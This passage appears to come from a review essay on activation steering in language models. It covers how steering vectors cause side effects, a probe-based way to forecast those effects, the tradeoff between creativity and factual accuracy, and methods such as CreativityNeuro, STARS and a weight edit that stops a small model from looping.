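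Several of the 67 behaviours concern writing, including sensory and atmospheric detail, surprising ideas, humour, a consistent tone, imitation of a given style, and imagination within set constraints. In Gemma-3-4B, the vectors for style imitation and for imagination within constraints did not reliably change the behaviours they were meant to change. This fits Bas and Novak's earlier finding that a vector is a poor substitute for a prompt when a user wants a specific voice.

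The fall in punchiness is the clearest stylistic drawback in the published figures, but the judge scored it on all the prompts, most of which did not ask for advertising copy. A vector built for explaining refusals can therefore make a model wordier and less vivid, though we can't tell from this result how it would affect a short story. The researchers also didn't measure whether steered responses became more alike, since they scored each response separately for surprising ideas.

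The elaboration pattern suggests that a vector added for an unrelated purpose could unintentionally change the style of fiction, making spare prose more expansive or stripping detail from a richly described scene. A writer might not connect the change with the vector, because the vector's name doesn't refer to style.

### Effects that differ by direction

In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because an exhaustive answer includes caveats, while an answer that dwells on uncertainty covers less of the topic.

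Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. When the researchers split the prompts in half at random, these pairs almost always showed the same pattern of signs in both halves, so measurement noise is an unlikely explanation.

The cosine similarity between two steering vectors, a common shortcut for predicting side effects, cannot account for effects that differ depending on which behaviour is steered. The similarity between a thoroughness vector and an uncertainty vector is the same in either order, so any rule based on it must make the same prediction for the effect of steering thoroughness on uncertainty and the effect of steering uncertainty on thoroughness. When one effect is positive and the other negative, at least one prediction is wrong.

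Cosine similarity predicted side effects poorly, even though the effects two behaviours have on each other usually have the same sign. It explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. In Gemma-3-12B, the unrefined measure explained about 1%.

Refusal is the most important case for alignment. Developers sometimes treat a new vector as safe if it has low similarity to the refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that similarity and the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models. They tested ordinary and borderline requests, not jailbreaks, but a check that fails on those requests is hard to rely on for more difficult ones.

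### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues then developed a way to predict side effects without steering the model. It works as follows:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses from the model. Record the activations at the layer to be steered and at another layer four or five layers later, and have the judge score each response for all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour, fit a probe r, a list of weights that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
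3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. Multiply the steering vector v by W to estimate how the push will look when it reaches the later layer.
5. Compute ⟨Wv,r⟩. A positive result predicts that the behaviour will increase, and a negative result predicts that it will decrease.

Suppose activations have two entries, the thoroughness vector is (0, 1) and the uncertainty vector is (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is zero. Let W turn the thoroughness vector into (1, 0.5) and the uncertainty vector into (0.5, −1), and let the probes be (0.2, 0.6) for thoroughness and (0.8, 0.2) for uncertainty. The predicted effect of steering toward thoroughness on uncertainty is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The predicted effect of steering toward uncertainty on thoroughness is 0.5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.5. The two predictions can have opposite signs because the method represents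 the steered behaviour by a vector and the measured one by a probe.

To test the method, the researchers withheld the measured side effects of one behaviour at a time and had the method predict them. For the largest tenth of predicted effects, it got the direction of change right 68% of the time in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

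When a flagged effect was among the largest in the data, the predicted direction was right at least 90% of the time. But only about a fifth of the largest effects were flagged, so a developer who tested only the flagged effects would miss most of the largest ones.

The new method improves on cosine similarity by less than the study's criticism of that measure might suggest. Where both methods could make a prediction, the new method was 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate about the direction of side effects, a difference that could be due to chance. It was better at ranking a vector's side effects across the whole list. Unlike cosine similarity, it can also make predictions for behaviours without a working vector.

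The method did not predict the size of effects well. An effect's size depends mostly on which behaviour is measured, since some behaviours change easily whichever vector is used. A list of the behaviours that had changed most under other vectors identified the largest effects better than the method did, but making such a list requires many steering experiments.

Better probes would improve accuracy most. Replacing the estimate Wv with the real change in activation, measured while steering the model, improved accuracy only modestly. The probes were trained on ordinary text and seem to be inaccurate on some of the activations that steering produces.

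A developer could still use the method to decide what to test first. For instance, before adding an honesty vector to a writing assistant, they could fit a probe for vivid description on ordinary stories and see whether it predicts less vivid writing. They would then need to generate steered stories to check.

### Correcting a side effect

An obvious way to correct a known side effect is to add a second instruction or vector. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* after finding that ordinary prompts cause side effects too.

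One study asked eight models to adopt one of 13 styles, such as friendly, professional or curious, and had a judge compare each response with a neutral one. If a style had no effect on another trait, the styled response would win half the comparisons for that trait. On average, 55.8% of the possible side effects were statistically significant and moved the win rate at least 10 percentage points from 50%. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked to be friendly, for example, the judge rated its response more professional than the neutral one in only 37.6% of comparisons. The similarity in meaning between two style names explained just 12.9% of the variation in win rates.

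Side effects are therefore not unique to steering. The two studies used different behaviours and scores, so their results can't show whether steering or prompting causes more of them.

Cho and colleagues chose one strong side effect for each model in each of two kinds of conversation, and tried to reverse it by prompting, steering, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. These methods often reduced the side effect, but they commonly weakened the style the user had asked for. The researchers attribute this to the text itself, because the words that make a reply friendly often also make it less professional. If so, a more precise steering vector would not remove the conflict.

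### One vector, four tasks

Correcting one vector with another also assumes that their effects add up, but Hewitt (2026) showed in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that they don't always. The note, published that November, tests two ideas that often accompany the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that directions correspond to concepts. The ideas are that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

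In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v and four strengths. Adding v at the first strength steered the model toward one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not toward the other three. Each of the other strengths steered it toward a different task. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, each of which steered the model toward a different task. Their sum steered it toward a third, unrelated task.

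So a vector may not have a single meaning, even in one model at one layer. A name such as "honesty" describes the examples or training goal that produced the vector, and may not match what the vector does at twice the strength or alongside another vector. In the earlier tests, combined style vectors weakened each other, which may be a milder form of the same problem.

The result may also matter for activation capping, because the size of a cap's correction varies from token to token. A direction that works as intended for small corrections could have other effects for large ones. Neither Hewitt nor Ong and colleagues tested a cap.

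The main objection is that Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors with these unusual properties. Nobody building an honesty vector from contrasting examples is trying to make the model switch tasks as the vector's strength changes. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is not obviously more natural than a trained vector, and that trained vectors steer better, but accepts that someone might find a definition of "natural" that excludes these cases. The experiments prove that such vectors exist but don't establish how often ordinary methods produce them.

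Ong and colleagues' data help with that question because they used difference-of-means vectors at several strengths. A straight line was a poor fit for 12% to 23% of the prompt-level results, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was usually small. The effects of ordinary vectors therefore mostly grew steadily with λ within a range chosen to keep the text fluent. This is some reassurance about moderate steering, but not about the stronger settings used in many other experiments.

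### The case for linear methods

Hewitt acknowledges that steering vectors and linear probes work well and does not recommend abandoning them, but objects to treating linearity as a general fact about language models. Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak claim, that some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong claim, that all or nearly all of them do. Hewitt's counterexamples are a serious problem for the strong claim but are compatible with the weak one.

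A vector can be useful even if only the weak claim is true. Even Ong and colleagues' forecasting method is linear at every step, and it predicts the direction of large side effects well above chance. Linear methods are also easy to build, adjust or switch off, which makes them practical to test. The tests should use the exact strength and combination of vectors that the developer plans to deploy, and they should cover behaviours beyond the intended one.

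## Steering toward creativity, and what it does to accuracy

Researchers have also built steering methods to make text more creative or more varied. These methods worked in several experiments from 2026, at least on short tests, so whether steering narrows a model's outputs depends on the vector and how researchers apply it. But steering toward creativity also made models less accurate, and steering toward accuracy made them somewhat less creative.

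### A creativity vector and its effect on trivia

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Anthropic also used for its persona vectors. They started from 50 sets of three words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". In one prompt, they asked for a creative story of at most five sentences that avoided the obvious plot, which for these words was filling a vehicle at a petrol station. In another, they asked for a straightforward, coherent story with the same words.

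The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of each story, then subtracted the mean for the straightforward stories from the mean for the creative ones to get a vector v. They chose the layer where v changed the stories most reliably (layer 14 in Llama and 16 in Qwen) and added λv at that layer for every token the model wrote.

Accuracy on TriviaQA, a collection of general knowledge questions, was the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one. The stories received a surprise score based on the average distance in meaning between consecutive sentences.

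| Model | λ | Correct on TriviaQA | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 |
| Llama | 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 |
| Llama | 1 | 46.2% | 0.053 |
| Llama | 2 | 44.0% | 0.057 |
| Qwen | −2 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| Qwen | 0 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| Qwen | 1 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| Qwen | 2 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Steering toward creativity at λ = 2 lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points in Llama and 11.2 in Qwen. Steering away from creativity at λ = −2 raised it by 4.0 and 5.0 points, respectively. With 2,000 sampled questions, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these changes.

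Steering away from creativity cut the stories' surprise scores by 24% in Llama and 27% in Qwen, while steering toward it raised them by only 12% and 5%. Glazer and colleagues describe the increase as consistent, but Qwen's score was slightly below its unsteered value at both λ = 1 and λ = 1.5, where accuracy had already fallen by about 7 points.

A bad story can also get a high surprise score, since five unrelated sentences would score very well. The researchers published fluency checks for a different intervention, described below, but not for steering. The score applies to one story at a time, so it does not measure how varied a set of stories is.

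### Steering toward factuality

Glazer and colleagues built a factuality vector by having each model answer 500 TriviaQA questions and contrasting the correct answers with the incorrect ones in the same way. They then tested both vectors on the Alternative Uses Test and the Divergent Association Task.

| Test and model | Unsteered | Toward factuality | Away from factuality | Toward creativity | Away from creativity |
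|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses, Llama | 19.29 | 18.33 | 22.38 | 28.57 | 16.24 |
| Alternative uses, Qwen | 10.08 | 9.95 | 10.97 | 10.51 | 9.81 |
| Word association, Llama | 74.65 | 74.15 | 74.53 | 74.36 | 70.60 |
| Word association, Qwen | 68.10 | 60.68 | 70.61 | 73.67 | 65.45 |

Steering toward factuality lowered all four scores, but three of the drops were 5% or less and could be noise. The fourth, Qwen's word association score, fell by 7.4 points, which is more than one standard deviation in the human reference group. Steering toward creativity had larger effects overall, raising Llama's score for alternative uses by almost half.

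This is the closest available test of whether steering for truthfulness reduces creativity. The results suggest that it does, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. The researchers did not report how much the factuality vector improved accuracy, so a developer can't weigh the gain in accuracy against the loss of creativity. The researchers also did not apply this vector to stories.

Factuality here means recalling the right answer, which is different from honesty. A model that can't recall the answer can still be honest by answering "I don't know", and a vector that makes it do this more often might not affect the fiction it writes.

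### Why creativity and error might be linked

The creativity vector had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the hallucination direction (the reverse of the factuality vector) in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. Pushing Qwen's activations 1 unit toward factuality therefore also moves them 0.74 units away from creativity. As a control, the researchers compared both vectors with a direction for positive sentiment. The similarities were close to zero in Llama but −0.46 and −0.39 in Qwen, so in Qwen both vectors also point partly away from positive sentiment.

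Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to side effects, so Glazer and colleagues were right to look for other evidence. They took one component at a time, either an attention head or a quarter of a feed-forward network, and replaced its output with the average value of that output. This removes the component's response to the particular text. They ranked the components by how much replacing each one reduced creativity on two story benchmarks, then tested the ten most important on factual questions.

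Removing some of the ten raised accuracy much more than removing a typical one of 200 random components did. Fluency and answer length hardly changed. In published examples, the altered Llama corrected real mistakes, such as the original model's claim that cataplexy, rather than narcolepsy, is the disorder that makes people suddenly fall asleep. Other gains came from answering in the requested form. For example, the original model began describing the film *A Wrinkle in Time* instead of giving a date when asked when it came out in Canada.

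Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a structural feature of current models, but it may instead result from the prompts they used. The creative prompt told the model to avoid the most obvious use of the words, and the right answer to a trivia question is often the most obvious association. A vector that pushes the model away from obvious continuations would make stories less predictable and trivia answers worse. The factuality vector may have a similar problem. The correct and incorrect answers came from different questions, so the vector could partly represent how familiar a question is.

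If this explanation is right, steering toward other kinds of creativity, such as richer description or a more distinctive voice, may not reduce accuracy. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it used only one definition of a creative story.

### Creativity by changing weights

CreativityNeuro, the method that Schapiro and colleagues published in July 2026, strengthens selected weights instead of adding a vector. It needs only short instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". As the model reads each set, the software scores every weight by

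importance = size of the weight × size of the input it receives, summed over all tokens.

A weight of 0.5 that receives inputs of size 4 has a score of 2 per token, while a weight of 1.5 that receives inputs of size 0.2 has a score of 0.3. The software selects the weights with the highest scores on the creative instructions, leaves out any that also score highly on the uncreative instructions, and multiplies the remaining selected weights by a constant greater than 1.

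The researchers compared CreativityNeuro with contrastive activation addition on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built the steering vector by contrasting the highest-scoring quarter of a model's own word lists from the Divergent Association Task with the lowest-scoring quarter. On that test, steered models averaged at the 93.9th percentile of human scores and CreativityNeuro models at the 94.1st, a negligible difference. Prompting averaged the 87.9th percentile, and a steering vector built from the creative and uncreative instructions alone did no better, at the 87.8th.

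Schapiro and colleagues then recruited 720 people to rate longer answers. The answers came from the Alternative Uses Test and the Task Task, in which the model invents a game show challenge in three or four sentences. Each person rated five answers from the original model and five from an altered one without knowing which was which. The table gives CreativityNeuro's average effect in standard deviations.

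| Task | Rating | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | Originality | +0.36 |
| Alternative uses | Surprise | +0.43 |
| Game show challenges | Originality | +0.40 |
| Game show challenges | Creativity | +0.24 |

These gains are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 means a randomly chosen rating of the edited model is higher than a randomly chosen rating of the original about 60% of the time. Originality on the alternative uses improved in all six models, significantly in four.

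The edited models' ideas were also less useful. One idea was to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters found it very original but not very practical. Originality and utility were already negatively correlated in the unedited models' answers (−0.49). The improvement in originality, surprise and utility combined was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). The edit may mainly have moved the models toward the original but impractical end of the range of answers they already gave.

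Activation steering matched CreativityNeuro on word association but did not reliably improve the human ratings. A likely reason is that its vector came from lists of words. A direction that separates good lists from bad ones may represent a preference for unusual nouns, which would help little in designing a game. Fierro and Roger also report in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* that weight steering often generalises further than activation steering. However, Schapiro and colleagues tested only one standard kind of activation steering. They also searched 96 combinations of settings for most models' weight edits, which appears to be more than they tried for the steering vectors.

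### Less repetition without more originality

The same experiment shows that steering can make responses more varied. In the original models, each model's ten most common words made up an average of 25.5% of its answers on the word association test. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families. Activation steering reduced the top-ten share to 18.9%, and CreativityNeuro reduced it to 15.3%.

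On the longer tasks, Schapiro and colleagues measured the average similarity in meaning between a model's responses.

| Reduction in similarity | Activation steering | CreativityNeuro |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses, within one model | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Alternative uses, between models | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Game show challenges, within one model | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Game show challenges, between models | 2.5% | 6.3% |

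Activation steering made the alternative uses more varied than CreativityNeuro did, but people did not reliably find them more original. Variety and originality therefore need to be measured separately.

Deshpande and colleagues also used contrastive activation addition, but they mostly found that steering made responses less varied. Their vectors pushed toward faults such as sycophancy, while Schapiro's team derived its vector from lists of words that differed widely in meaning. Deshpande's team also compared answers to different prompts, whereas Schapiro's compared answers to the same task. The two results are compatible, and together they show that a constant vector doesn't always narrow a model's outputs.

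The gains in variety were small. If two responses to the same request have a similarity of 0.80, a 6.6% reduction lowers it to about 0.75. That 0.05 drop is about a seventh of the distance in meaning that Olmo 3's stories lost in post-training, though the studies used different models and tasks.

CreativityNeuro also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The researchers tried to prevent this by also excluding weights that were important for MMLU questions, but accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They take this as evidence that the same weights support creative and factual work, but accept that the result may be due to how their method selects weights. Scaling up an equal number of random weights would show how much of the loss comes from disturbing the model at all.

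The definition of creativity may matter here, as in the trivia experiment. One of the six sets of instructions contrasts "Invent something" with "State a fact" and "Surprise me" with "Be accurate", so it treats accuracy as the opposite of creativity.

### Giving each response its own direction

Another approach is to steer responses away from each other instead of toward a shared goal. Suppose a story is equally likely to begin with a ship or a garden, so two independent responses differ half the time. If the same vector multiplies the odds of the ship by 20 in both responses, each begins with a ship 95% of the time, and they differ in only 9% of cases. If one response is steered toward the ship and the other equally strongly toward the garden, they differ in 91% of cases.

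*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called STARS, which is based on this principle. The model writes several responses to one prompt in parallel. At every token, STARS collects the activations of all the responses at one layer and computes a separate steering vector for each response. The vectors must be equal in length and at right angles to one another. Within these limits, STARS tries to maximise the volume that the steered activations span, which is greater when they point in more different directions.

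For two responses, this "volume" is the area of a parallelogram. If both activations are (3, 0, 0), the area is zero because they point the same way. Adding (0, 1, 0) to one and (0, 0, 1) to the other gives (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), whose parallelogram has an area of about 4.4. Finding the best vectors exactly would be too slow to repeat at every token, so STARS starts from random directions at right angles to all the activations and improves them in one step. This gets within about 2% of the slower method's result in roughly 3% of the time.

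The vectors are random directions with no fixed meaning such as "creative" or "honest", and each response receives its own. Giving every response the same random direction, as in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment, could reduce variety.

Zhu and colleagues first tested STARS on writing software tests. A varied set of tests should have higher coverage, meaning that it runs more of a program's lines. The table compares 20 tests per program from ordinary sampling with 20 from STARS at its stronger setting.

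| Model and method | Valid syntax | Test runs | Correct expected result | Coverage, one test | Coverage, all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B, ordinary | 89.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 2B, STARS | 79.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 33.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary | 18.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, STARS | 72.2% | 41.9% | 30.8% | 82.2% | 91.1% |

Coverage rose greatly in both models, and more of the tests were correct. However, Gemma also made more syntax errors.

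Much of the higher coverage may have come from better tests rather than more varied ones. A test that doesn't run adds little or nothing to coverage, and the share that ran more than tripled in both models. A clearer sign of variety is how much coverage rises as more tests are included. For Qwen, going from one test to all 20 added 2.8 percentage points with ordinary sampling and 8.9 with STARS. Gemma gained less than one point with either method.

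In a second experiment, the models proposed four scientific ideas for each of 118 keywords, and GPT-4.1 mini scored them out of 10. One score, fluency, reflects the number and variety of ideas. The results depended on temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. At a low temperature of 0.2, STARS raised the fluency of Qwen2.5-3B from 2.68 to 5.09, but at 1.0 it raised it only from 5.42 to 5.81.

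Turning up the temperature alone recovered most of the variety in this model, and STARS added a little more. Originality barely changed, from 6.22 to 6.30 at the higher temperature. STARS also increased the time per question from 3.0 to 5.0 seconds in this model, although the increase was much smaller in the other three. Zhu and colleagues did not test factual recall, so their results cannot show whether this kind of variety avoids the loss of accuracy.

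### Steering a model out of a loop

Removing severe repetition can also make a model more accurate. When asked to reason at length, the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to repeat the same few lines until it reaches its output limit. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired the model by editing 0.016% of its weights, which raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

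Barry (2026) explains the arithmetic in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a passage of productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It then computed a difference-of-means vector from productive reasoning to looping.

The edit applied to the feed-forward networks of two layers. Each network's output is a weighted sum of 3,584 fixed vectors, or columns, and some columns push the activation along the loop direction. In each layer, Astra chose the 64 columns that pushed hardest on looping text and subtracted six times their component along that direction. A column that used to push 1 unit toward looping now pushes 5 units away from it. The effect at each token is

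new activation = h + ⟨m,w⟩ × v,

where v is the loop direction, m is the list of numbers that determines how much of each column the network uses, and w is a fixed list that is zero except for the edited columns.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, point out that this is a form of activation steering. The direction stays the same, while the strength depends on the current activations. Heyman and Vandeputte's method for imitating a prompt works similarly, except that it can push only one way along its direction. Whether a change is made to the weights or the activations can therefore matter less than the direction it adds.

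Another edit of the same model supports this. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to find a small set of weights to change, then matched the accuracy of such an edit by adding three constant vectors to the original model. Adding Syed's edit at half strength to Astra's raised the score from 52.1% to 62.2% in the same tests and halved the number of tokens.

The choice of direction affected accuracy. During Astra's search, removing the loop component from every column in the two layers raised accuracy on a set of training problems from about 9% to 33%, while removing a random direction raised it to only 12.5%. The final edit raised it to 55%. It also reduced the share of MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit from 93% to 33.1%.

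The increase does not mean the model learned new mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) notes that the original model already scores 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, as it is by default. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

Reducing repetition also made Qwen more accurate, because looping had prevented it from finishing its answers. So although steering toward creativity can lower accuracy, some kinds of variety can increase without doing so. But the tests of the Astra edit covered mathematics and following instructions, and did not measure whether separate answers became more varied.

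### From short tests to long writing

The creativity tests in these experiments used short texts, from a ten-word list to a five-sentence story. Their results may not carry over to a chapter or a novel.

A surprising turn between sentences can improve a five-sentence story, but a chapter with one in every sentence would be exhausting and hard to follow. Longer fiction also depends on things the short tests barely measure, such as whether a character's motives make sense and whether an early detail matters later. A vector that raises the surprise score could make these worse.

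The effects of steering can also build up. When Herbster and colleagues steered a model toward compassion, repetition increased over ten turns of conversation. A creativity vector that causes no visible repetition in five sentences might still cause it after fifty paragraphs.

Even if each steered story were better, a collection of them could be less varied. A constant vector might make every story strange in the same way, much as several of Llama's characters used the same ornate words when Lu and colleagues steered it away from the assistant. Steered answers on the Alternative Uses Test were less similar to each other than unsteered ones, which is evidence against such sameness in single sentences. But stories can be alike in many more ways, including plot, pacing and type of ending.

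The loss of accuracy might also affect fiction differently. TriviaQA tests facts that a model learned in training, while keeping a story consistent requires information from earlier in the text. A steered model might answer fewer trivia questions correctly and still write consistently about a character who was given a brother earlier in the story.

When steering toward creativity reduces accuracy, an operator can avoid some of the tradeoff by changing λ between requests, using a creativity vector for a fairy tale and switching it off for a history question. This is harder when one piece of writing needs both creativity and accuracy, as in a historical novel with invented characters and real dates.
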